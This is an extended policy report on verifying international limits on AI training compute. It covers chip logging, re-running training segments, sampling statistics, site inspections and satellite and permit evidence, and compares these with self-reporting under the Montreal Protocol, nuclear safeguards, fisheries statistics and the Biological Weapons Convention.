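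These logs are useful only if the owner cannot alter them unnoticed. Chips therefore need secure boot, a feature meant to let them run only approved firmware, and inspectors must check a sample of chips for physical tampering. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already been sold, many without the necessary features, and that governments might be unable to upgrade or even locate them. A violator with enough of these older chips could train outside the scheme, so the scheme can reliably detect only runs above a certain size.

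Baker and colleagues consider separate recording devices that would not rely on the chips' own security. Network taps, for example, could copy the data passing between servers. A single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so the taps would have to keep random samples or process the data immediately. Nobody has yet worked out how to tell from such samples whether a cluster ran only the declared program.

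### Re-running parts of the training

The owner writes the training transcript, so it could also be made up. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed ways to test whether a transcript produced a given model. A government that routinely repeated entire training runs would need as much computing power for audits as all the developers combined, so inspectors can instead re-run a few randomly chosen segments. They load the checkpoint from the start of a segment, train the model on the data the transcript lists, and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

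Even an honest segment will not match exactly, because AI hardware introduces small random differences. Choi and colleagues use a measure of error from earlier research that takes this into account:

error = |R − B| ÷ ½(|R − A| + |B − A|)

A is the starting checkpoint, B is the checkpoint the owner declared for the end of the segment, and R is the inspectors' own result. The vertical bars mean the distance between two sets of weights. The formula compares the mismatch between B and R with the distance the weights moved during the segment. A perfect match gives 0, while two equally long moves in unrelated directions give about 1.4. Inspectors have to set a tolerance between those values that is loose enough to avoid accusing honest developers but strict enough to reject false segments.

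Re-running training takes a lot of compute, so Choi and colleagues added a test that needs less and that inspectors can apply to every segment. It works because a model's error is unusually low, for a short time, on data it has just trained on. Inspectors take the model's average error on examples it has never seen and subtract its error on an example from the segment. If the model trained on that segment, the difference should jump at the next checkpoint and then slowly fade. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 and in the Pythia family of models, and it was clearer in a Pythia model with a billion parameters than in one with 70 million. The pattern disappeared when they compared the checkpoints with data in a different order from the one used in training.

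Inspectors can use the same effect to estimate how much of the declared data a developer might have skipped. They find the memory score below which 10% of unseen examples fall. If the model had trained on everything in the segment, very few of the segment's examples should score that low. If 2% of them do, the developer may have skipped up to about a fifth of the segment (2% divided by 10%). The estimate is rough, but inspectors need only a small sample of the data to make it.

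A dishonest developer might also construct a false training history that leads to the right final model. To make this harder, Choi and colleagues require the developer to fix the random starting weights and the order of the data in advance, in a way that inspectors can check. Their tests caught the known types of forgery, and the extra compute needed was as little as 1.3% of that used in the original training. For the declared run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that would be about 10²³ FLOP, or three days on 1,000 H100s.

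These results are promising but come from small models. Choi and colleagues call their methods an opening proposal and do not claim that they are provably secure. Baker and colleagues point out that experimental testing has been limited and that misleading training code could require further checks. They also note that developers cannot fix the order of the data in advance when a model generates its own training data during training. This is a serious gap because some forms of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores, work this way and are now common in frontier training.

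Choi and colleagues also assume that the inspectors can see the data and weights and will keep them secret. The United States and China are unlikely to trust each other with either. Baker and colleagues suggest using a small computing cluster that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply and operate the machines, while the developer would control what information leaves the cluster, perhaps allowing only a "pass" or "fail" result.

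The same approach works for some of the other jobs at the site. Inspectors could re-run a random sample of customers' requests, or repeat a physics simulation between two saved states. Customers might object if an operator stored their requests for this purpose, so the operator would need strict rules on storage and access. Inspectors would also have to check how much computation each job needed, because an owner could declare a real job but exaggerate how much computation it needed.

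### How many samples are enough?

Suppose a share p of the segments in a transcript is false and inspectors choose n segments at random. The chance that one sample misses the false segments is 1 − p, and the chance that all n miss them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the segments are false, a sample of 300 will include at least one false segment about 95% of the time. For the same probability, inspectors need 29 samples if 10% are false and about 3,000 if 0.1% are false. When the false share is small, the number of samples needed is roughly 3 divided by that share.

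The number of segments inspectors must re-run hardly depends on how many the run contains, so they can save compute by dividing it into shorter segments. Re-running 300 segments takes 30% of the original compute if the declared run has 1,000 segments, and 3%, or about a week on 1,000 H100s, if it has 10,000. But each segment needs a saved checkpoint. For a model with 100 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, 10,000 checkpoints take up at least two petabytes.

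The 95% figure also assumes that the test recognises every false segment it examines. If it recognises only half of them, 300 samples will expose a transcript with 1% false segments 78% of the time. Honest developers can also fail the test. If one honest segment in a thousand fails by chance, an inspector who tests 300 will see at least one failure about 26% of the time. An agreement therefore needs a procedure for follow-up tests before anyone calls a failed segment a violation. The selection must also be random, and the owner must hand over a fixed version of the records before learning which segments the inspectors will test.

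None of this helps inspectors find a site that the owner never declared. They can sample only the segments on their list, and a secret run in another building adds none to it. If every listed segment is genuine, p is zero and inspectors will find no false ones, however many samples they take. Chip logs have the same limit. If the thousand chips from the earlier example are in an undeclared warehouse, no sample of the 20,000 declared chips will include them.

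Shavit therefore combines chip inspections with monitoring of the supply chain, so that governments know how many chips each owner should have. Scher and Thiergart also consider tracking chips more reliable than searching for secret data centres. A chip register can show only that chips are missing, so members would need other evidence, such as satellite images, to find out where they went.

### Access to chips, buildings and staff

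In attestation, a chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement about the software it has run. This could give inspectors the most direct evidence of a chip's activity. In principle, it could tie a finished model to specific code and data. Baker and colleagues outline ways to stop an owner from deleting unfavorable signed statements. The British AI Security Institute has used related technology in a pilot project to evaluate AI models without exposing confidential information.

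The difficulty is security. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains that the H100 already has a built-in key and secure boot, but Nvidia designed them for cloud customers who share hardware, and they do not protect the chip from a physical attack by its owner. A treaty would have to assume that the owner might be a government with its own laboratories. Intel also counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of similar features. A hardware flaw often cannot be fixed after manufacture, so governments might have to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

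*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sets a lower and more realistic standard than perfect security. A state could break into individual chips in a laboratory but would struggle to break into thousands, and the attacks could leave evidence for inspectors. A hidden weakness added during design or manufacturing is more worrying because it could affect every chip in a production run. Each side would therefore have doubts about chips designed or made under the other's control.

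Site inspections require no new technology. Inspectors can enter a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. H100 servers usually hold eight chips each, so the declared site's 20,000 chips should fill about 2,500 servers, which a small team could count quickly. Inspectors can also confirm that electricity meters cover the entire site. Shavit notes the precedent of the START treaties on nuclear weapons, under which Russia allowed American inspectors to make random checks of its missiles. Unlike missiles, though, calculations aren't visible, so a visit can confirm how many chips the site has but not what they did last month.

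People who work at the site may know whether the declaration is accurate. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding those at Microsoft, and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's first Gemini models. The engineers who schedule jobs at the declared site would probably know whether half of its capacity really went to customers. Inspectors could show them the relevant part of the declaration in private and ask whether it matches what they saw.

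Employee testimony can expose a false declaration, but only if employees can speak safely. Baker and colleagues suggest having many employees regularly visit an office that the inspectors control, so that a visit does not mark anyone as an informant. Rewards could also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, paid whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. However, a government could restrict a secret run to a few carefully chosen people, and AI systems that take over engineering work may reduce the number of possible witnesses. A lack of reports is therefore only weak evidence that a declaration is true.

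### Which of these checks are ready?

The main reports largely agree about which checks could begin soon and which still need development.

| Check | Access needed | Baker and colleagues, 2025 | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026 | Scher and Thiergart, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspections | Entry to data centres | Useful support, but inspectors can miss hidden sites | Deployable now | Possible immediately |
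| Compute accounting | Meters and a tested list of jobs | Important modelling problems remain | Rough power monitoring deployable; AI-specific monitoring near-term | Hard to make reliable against a determined state |
| Re-running segments | Data, code and checkpoints on trusted machines | Detecting forged records is an open problem | Needs research and development | Needs a data centre that both sides trust, "a tall order" |
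| Chip attestation | Secure chips and checks for tampering | Current chips probably not secure enough | Needs research and development at treaty standard | Needs better protection against tampering |
| Monitoring devices beside chips | Installation at the site | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Needs research and development | One version could take under two years to design and test |
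| Interviews and whistleblowers | Private contact with staff | Simple to start; reliability unclear | Not covered | Likely to be effective |

Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their plan requires special monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where inspectors could analyse confidential information.

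Scher and Thiergart sound more optimistic, since they think states could verify many agreements even at short notice. The difference is mostly about access, because Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and argue that intrusive inspections can often substitute for missing technology. Harack and colleagues deliberately make the problem harder by assuming developers can spread training over many small sites and governments will use AI for secret work that the rules must also cover. For the next few years, the more cautious verdict seems the safer guide, because a government that would not share its data is unlikely to give foreign inspectors free access to its most valuable data centres.

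Progress also depends on money and time. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one main type of monitoring device, and another $2–10 million expected for related hardware in 2025. By comparison, the chips at the declared site would cost $600 million at $30,000 each. For meters built into chips, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for widespread use. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to begin with inspections, ordinary records and interviews.

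From the declaration alone, the other members could tell only that the state had reported a run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and whether its figures were consistent. They could not confirm that the run stayed below the threshold. If they also had the training records and could test them on trusted machines, they could conclude that the declared training very probably took place as described. They would still depend on the owner to report the number of chips, so a second run could remain hidden.

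With access to the site, inspectors could confirm the chip count, install meters and question staff. If they then accounted for more than 95% of capacity, they would have good grounds to say that the declared model stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP at that site. If they accounted for only 80%, they could still rule out a separate run of 10²⁵ FLOP there, but they could not rule out enough extra training to push the declared model over the threshold.

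## How has self-reporting worked in other treaties?

Governments have reported on their own conduct under other agreements for decades. Outsiders have sometimes shown that these reports were false or incomplete, but they needed their own evidence to do so. Scientists exposed secret production of an ozone-destroying gas by sampling the air, and nuclear inspectors used dust from a laboratory to catch North Korea misreporting. Researchers who doubted China's reported fish catches had only a statistical model, and governments that suspect a secret biological weapons programme have often had even less evidence.

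### The gas that nobody reported making

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every country has ratified, phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Each year the parties report how much of each chemical they produced, traded and destroyed. The reports are due by 30 September of the following year, but 17.7% of parties missed that deadline in 2023, according to the *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025) by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that investigates environmental crime. A committee of parties can ask a government to explain its figures, but it can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it.

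One of the chemicals is CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam. Reported production had fallen almost to zero by 2006, and the worldwide ban took full effect in 2010. Old foam and cooling equipment still held large amounts of the gas and leaked it slowly, so scientists expected emissions to continue but decline.

They could test this because CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere, and two scientific networks measure it at remote sites around the world. The gas has an atmospheric lifetime of about 57.5 years, which means that roughly 1.7% of it breaks down each year. The basic calculation works like that for a leaking tank:

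emissions = amount destroyed + change in the amount present

Between 2002 and 2012, the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell by about 0.85% a year, so emissions replaced about half of what broke down. The fall should have accelerated as the gas left in old foam ran out. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that it instead slowed to about 0.4% a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. Using a simple model of the atmosphere, they estimated that emissions rose from an average of 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 tonnes in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000.

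A change in the winds that carry CFC-11 up to the stratosphere, where it breaks down, could also have slowed its decline. Montzka and colleagues found in three-dimensional simulations that this might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by 50%, which pointed to a new source in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, autumn air samples with more CFC-11 also contained more of other industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia, a link that had not existed before 2013. Old foam was an unlikely cause, because the share of its gas escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years. The best explanation was new, unreported production.

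Measurements at remote sites could not show which country was responsible. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used two stations much closer to the source, in South Korea and Japan. By combining the gas concentrations measured there with wind records, they traced at least 40–60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. *Factsheet for two papers* (2021), from the US ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA, puts the region's emissions at about 7,200 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 and 15,000 in 2014–2017.

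The EIA had meanwhile bought chemicals from Chinese suppliers, tested them and found CFC-11 in mixtures for making foam, its likely use. Yang (2024) reports in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* that when the group presented its findings at a treaty meeting in July 2018, the Chinese delegation called the accusations "baseless" and said its own investigation so far did not support them. But between August and October, Chinese officials inspected 1,172 companies, found CFC-11 in products from ten of them, and discovered two production sites with a total of 29.9 tonnes. In November, China acknowledged that its monitoring system for these chemicals was "extremely weak".

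The 29.9 tonnes came to less than half a percent of the rise in eastern China's annual emissions. Yang explains that Chinese regulators watched the roughly 50 licensed chemical producers closely, but the foam industry consisted of many small firms, and the illegal producers operated in secret. The government may therefore have honestly reported the factories it knew about, without knowing that its reports were false.

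The emissions soon fell. In *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) measured a drop of 18,000 tonnes (± 6,000) from 2018 to 2019, which returned global emissions to about their 2008–2012 level. Eastern China accounted for 60% (± 30 percentage points) of the decline since 2014–2017. They think stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere was probably the cause. The fall began too early for the pandemic to explain it.

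Air measurements were good enough to prove a violation, but scientists still do not know how much CFC-11 the illegal factories made. Most of the gas stays in the foam for years, so production could have been several times larger than the extra emissions. Montzka and colleagues estimate production at 25,000–100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018, a fourfold range.

The parties also never formally found that China had broken the treaty. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXI/3*, adopted in 2019, they asked any government that learned it had exceeded its limit to explain the circumstances, and reminded all governments to correct old reports. Both requests again relied on self-reporting. China did much more than the decision required. By Yang's account, it introduced a whistleblower hotline, portable gas detectors and, in 2024, heavier penalties.

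CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, calls the episode the "first known substantive violation" of the treaty and quotes Montzka's view that the protocol appears to have passed a major test. That view is fair, but the parties were also lucky that the scientific networks already existed and that two stations happened to be downwind of the factories. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, acknowledges that nobody could locate the source of the remaining emissions because too few stations cover the rest of the world. It lists southern and south-eastern Asia, the Middle East, southern Africa and parts of South America as priorities for new stations (Ozone Secretariat 2026).

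Similar disputes continue over hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), strong greenhouse gases that the protocol now also covers. For 2015–2022, the Environmental Investigation Agency (2024) attributes to China up to half of the worldwide gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), how to deal with such gaps was one of the more contentious issues at that year's meeting, so even clear measurements do not settle what the parties should do.

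### Iraq's hidden programme and North Korea's plutonium

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and let its inspectors check it. These requirements are much stronger than anything in the Montreal Protocol. But until the 1990s the inspectors spent nearly all their time on declared material at declared sites.

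Inspections that check only what a country declares can miss what it leaves out, as happened in Iraq. Inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found the declared reactor fuel in place. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings close to the ones they had been inspecting. Iraq's declaration had been largely correct about the material it listed but far from complete, so more frequent checks of the declared fuel would not have exposed the programme.

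In North Korea, the declaration itself was wrong. The government told the IAEA in May 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from spent reactor fuel, on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the laboratory with cloths and had the particles analysed. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how old the separated plutonium is. If t is the number of years since separation, then

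americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 ≈ 2^(t ÷ 14.3) − 1

The ratio is about 5% after one year and 16% after three. The samples from North Korea gave several different ages, so technicians had separated plutonium at least three times, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. But the dust could not show whether the missing amount was a few more grams or the several kilograms needed for a bomb. To find out, the inspectors asked to visit two undeclared sites they suspected held waste from the process.

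North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA reported the violation to the Security Council. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme from 1994, but the deal collapsed, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The inspectors had caught the false declaration within months, using a method the government apparently did not expect, but detection did not stop the programme.

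The IAEA responded to both cases mainly with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997. States that accept it must also declare uranium mines, nuclear fuel cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of certain equipment, such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can take environmental samples and visit more locations, usually with 24 hours' notice. They can therefore look for contradictions across a whole industry, whereas before they compared a list of fuel with the fuel in storage. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it remains voluntary. Iran applied it provisionally and stopped in 2021.

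### Fish catches that were too high to be true

States report their annual fish catches to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which uses them to publish world totals. The FAO can ask questions and fill in missing figures with estimates, but it has no inspectors at the docks.

Watson and Pauly (2001), in *Systematic distortions in world fisheries catch trends*, suspected that China was overstating its fish catches. They built a statistical model that predicted catches in each part of the ocean from conditions such as depth and plankton growth. The model worked reasonably well for most of the world, but for Chinese waters in 1999 it predicted 5.5 million tonnes, while China had reported 10.1 million. Watson and Pauly blamed a system that promoted officials for raising output. They also noted that China's reported catches stopped growing after the government adopted a policy of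 zero growth in catches in the late 1990s.

The error mattered beyond China because China's catch was such a large part of the world total. According to the official figures, the world's catch had grown by about 330,000 tonnes a year since 1988, but with Watson and Pauly's correction, it had shrunk by about 360,000 tonnes a year. Governments that relied on the official total might have thought the oceans could support more fishing.

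Chinese officials defended their statistics. The FAO replied that it had already doubted them and had therefore been publishing world totals with and without China. In 2008, after an agricultural census, China cut its own reported production for 2006 by more than 10%, including over 2 million tonnes of wild catch.

The revision supports the suspicion of over-reporting, but it does not prove that the model had the right number. *High fishery catches through trophic cascades in China* (Szuwalski, Burgess and colleagues, 2017) showed that catches in the East China Sea could plausibly have been as high as reported. Heavy fishing had removed many large predators, so the smaller fish they ate could have multiplied.

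China appears to have under-reported the catch of its vessels fishing far from home. *China's distant-water fisheries in the 21st century* (Pauly et al., 2014) estimated that these vessels caught about 4.6 million tonnes a year in 2000–2011, while China reported an average of 368,000 tonnes a year to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization. China apparently over-reported catches at home, where growth pleased officials' superiors. A body that receives self-reported data therefore has to ask what each person in the reporting chain gains from a higher or lower number.

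### Reports on biological research that nobody checks

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and production of biological weapons. Nearly 190 states belong to it, but it has no inspectorate. Since 1987, members have been expected to exchange annual reports, called confidence-building measures, which now cover high-security laboratories, national biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease and vaccine factories.

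For most of that time, fewer than half of the parties filed a report in any given year, and the share has recently risen to only slightly above half. Nothing happens to parties that don't file. No official body checks the reports, and some are available only to other parties. Governments can still learn from them, for example by noticing that a neighbour has failed to mention a new laboratory, but they have to do the analysis themselves.

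The Soviet Union filed reports in the late 1980s while it ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Outsiders had seen one possible sign of it in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. After the Soviet Union collapsed, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory, so the spores must have come through the air. Western governments learned much of the rest from defectors, the first of whom left in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

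The parties then spent years negotiating a protocol with declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and biodefence secrets at risk. States could raise similar objections to giving inspectors access to AI data centres. Biological work is hard to verify because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and making weapons may require only a small laboratory. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where permanent members have a veto. Russia did so in 2022 over American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council voted down its proposal for an investigation.

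### Which of these does AI training resemble?

| | Trace that outsiders can measure | Power to question a report | What can follow a false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Yes, in the air, but with a delay and gaps in coverage | A committee can ask questions; visits need an invitation | Advice, aid, warnings or loss of treaty privileges; no formal finding over CFC-11 |
| Nuclear safeguards | Yes, mostly at sites that inspectors can enter | Strong, including inspections | Referral to the Security Council |
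| Fish catches | Partly, through models and ship movements | The FAO can query figures and estimate missing ones | Corrected statistics |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Rarely | Other parties can ask; no body checks | Complaint to the Security Council |

Nuclear safeguards are the closest match for the physical side of AI training. Nuclear programmes and AI training both depend on scarce goods from a few suppliers and, at large scale, on big specialised sites. Iraq's buildings at Tuwaitha are comparable to a warehouse of undeclared chips next to a data centre whose records are in order. The Additional Protocol suggests addressing this by asking for declarations about the whole supply chain, which for AI might cover chip production, purchases, resales and data centres under construction. An owner who wanted to hide 20,000 chips would then have to falsify several sets of records, some of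 them kept by other companies.

The comparison fails once the work is finished, because plutonium leaves particles that inspectors can date years later, while a training run leaves nothing comparable on the chips or the floor. Even a careful owner may not manage to remove all the particles, and North Korea's technicians left theirs without meaning to. After a training run, only the model and whatever logs the owner kept remain, so someone has to set up secure logs before the run.

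A data centre gives off heat and draws electricity, but neither spreads through the atmosphere in a form that distant stations could measure, as CFC-11 does. Scientists knew that someone was making CFC-11 before they knew where, because the amount in the atmosphere did not match reported production. No one can measure the world's total training compute in that way. The nearest substitute is to compare the number of chips manufactured with the number declared. This would work only if chipmakers in every important country shared reliable records. Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China vary widely, so the count is still uncertain.

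Slow detection is another problem. CFC-11 emissions began to rise after 2012, and scientists published the evidence in 2018. The delay was tolerable because ozone damage builds up slowly and the factories had to keep producing to do more harm. A banned AI training run, however, could finish before a method as slow as air sampling detected it. Such a method could still be useful if it revealed hidden clusters that were likely to be used again.

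Watson and Pauly's fisheries model is only partly comparable to the compute accounting described earlier. Both compare a report with what was physically possible, but Watson and Pauly found a number that was too high, while an owner who wants to stay below a compute threshold will report one that is too low. A low figure is always physically possible, so inspectors can challenge it only by accounting for the rest of the owner's chips.

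Today's voluntary AI reports, such as those under the Hiroshima Process, are most like those under the Biological Weapons Convention, since many potential participants don't file reports and no outsider checks the ones that are filed. The Soviet case suggests that insiders would be the most likely to reveal the truth, and that false reports could continue for many years without an agreement's members being able to prove they were false.

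Even good evidence does not guarantee that a state will change course. The illegal foam suppliers that China closed were small and of little value to the government, which had a reputation and international funding to protect. Yang notes that at the July 2018 meeting, Japan warned it might struggle to maintain its contributions to the treaty's fund if production continued in recipient countries. North Korea's plutonium programme was strategic, and its government preferred to leave the treaty. A leading AI state that broke a training limit would probably value the model more than China valued cheap foam.

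## What can members learn about training in states that stay outside?

Members can usually find an outside state's largest AI data centres and estimate roughly how much training the chips there could do. They can rarely find out how much training took place, because the equipment that satellites and trade records reveal can either train a new model or serve customers.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods into three classes. Access-dependent methods, such as inspections, need the suspected state's permission. Hardware-dependent methods, such as chips that report their own location, need the chipmakers' cooperation. They might work in an outside state that buys foreign chips, but Scher and Thiergart warn that the chips' owners could fake the location. The third class, national technical means, needs neither the state's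 permission nor the chipmakers' cooperation. Its five methods are remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.

How well these methods work depends on the size of the cluster. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for MIRI that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. An appendix on locating chips rates each method for checks between countries:

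| H100-equivalents in cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Satellite and aerial images | Power monitoring | Supply-chain records | Black-market monitoring | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | No rating | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat useful | No rating | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
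| 100 | 117 days | No rating | No rating | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |

The times assume that each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, 2.5 times the rate in this report's earlier examples. The ratings also assume a treaty led by the United States and China, with access to chipmakers' sales records. The rating for supply-chain records is probably too favorable for a state outside the agreement.

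### Satellite and thermal images

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Analysts usually need a tip before they start looking for these features. For example, after news reports placed new Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's team searched the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

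Searching a whole country without a tip is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes satellite photographs as poorly suited to such searches and gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, photographing all of China once would cost more than $140 million. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites show cleared land and large buildings, but not individual fans.

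Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its computing power from its cooling equipment:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from other equipment. Analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, and the water flow listed in a permit gave almost exactly the same figure.

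Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, although product specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two. Misidentified equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch's analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW for a single Microsoft building, clearly too high a figure. Standard Amazon data centres can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious external fans.

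Photographs can also contradict public claims. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished in an image taken 18 days before the announcement, and that the steelwork was only nearing completion around August. Members could check an outside state's announcements in the same way.

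Thermal images may show whether a data centre is running. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips working day and night can keep a building within a narrow temperature range. Wasil and colleagues think this heat would be hard to hide, but they describe ways to try, such as building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water. Epoch AI gets some of its thermal images from drones, which members could not fly over an outside state without its consent.

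Ordinary photographs can provide weaker clues about whether a building is operating. At Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI inferred from coloured streaks left by moving fans, and at one building from cars parked outside, that buildings were operating. For another large campus in the region, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* simply assumes that each building starts operating three months after its structure is complete.

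Open-source coverage of data centres has grown quickly. Epoch AI launched its data-centre hub in November 2025 with 13 American sites, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A year later the hub covered 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 GW. Epoch AI estimates that its database includes 45% of the world's AI compute (90% confidence interval: 30–78%). Most of the sites are in the United States, so coverage of China is probably much lower.

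### Power and permit records

Large data centres need transmission lines that satellites can see. An owner could bury the lines, but Scher and colleagues note that the digging would be slow and visible. Members might also obtain electricity data from the grid, probably through espionage. Economists have used electricity consumption to question China's reported economic growth, and Wasil and colleagues similarly suggest comparing a site's energy use with its computing. They expect rough measurements to reveal only large violations.

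An owner can make even those measurements difficult by generating power on site. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a fairly easy way to hide at any scale, and Wasil and colleagues mention placing a data centre inside a power plant. Electricity data is therefore most useful when combined with images. Grid data may reveal that an ordinary-looking building draws far too much power, and images may show cooling towers at a site missing from that data.

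Permits add detail that photographs lack. In the United States, companies normally need air-quality permits for backup generators, and local authorities often publish the generators' number and capacity. Epoch AI's six sources for the power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, gave estimates between 139 and 190 MW. In Memphis, aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre, although the company had been offered permits for only 15.

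Chinese authorities publish some useful records too. Epoch AI used a local government notice about a "completion acceptance filing" to estimate when one of the Horinger buildings would start operating. But the American records are much richer, so members would have more public information about the United States if it stayed outside an agreement than about China if China did. Neither government is obliged to keep these records available to outsiders.

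### How much training could a 100 MW site do?

Suppose members find a site in an outside state and estimate its IT power at 100 MW. An H100 uses 700 watts at full load, or about 1.4 kW including its share of the server and other computing equipment. The site could therefore hold

100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 70,000 chips

At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation, the site's chips could perform 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The site would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in just over four days and 10²⁶ FLOP in about 41 days.

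If the power estimate is off by a factor of 1.4, the 90-day total could be anywhere from 1.6 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The type of chip can matter more. Epoch's figures imply that Horinger uses about 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent, while Colossus 2, which has newer chips, uses about 0.85 kW. So 100 MW could supply 48,000 or 118,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the chips.

The total also depends on the number format. The 10¹⁵ FLOP/s figure is for 16-bit numbers, but Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process twice as fast. If members knew neither the chip nor the format, the plausible total would range from about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP. They could be confident that the site was able to exceed a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, and fairly confident that it was able to exceed 10²⁶.

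All these totals are upper limits at the assumed utilisation. The owner would reach them only by using every chip for one training run for 90 days. The calculation is equally valid for a site that has never trained a model.

### Counting an outside state's chips

Members can also estimate how many chips the state has acquired. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* did this for China in April 2026 and included chips that Chinese companies rent abroad:

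| Source of chips | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Legal chip imports are the easiest to count because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. Smuggling estimates depend on a few known cases and a simulation. After news of an alleged plot by Supermicro executives to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, ChinaTalk raised its median smuggling estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues give an equally rough range of 100,000 to one million H100s.

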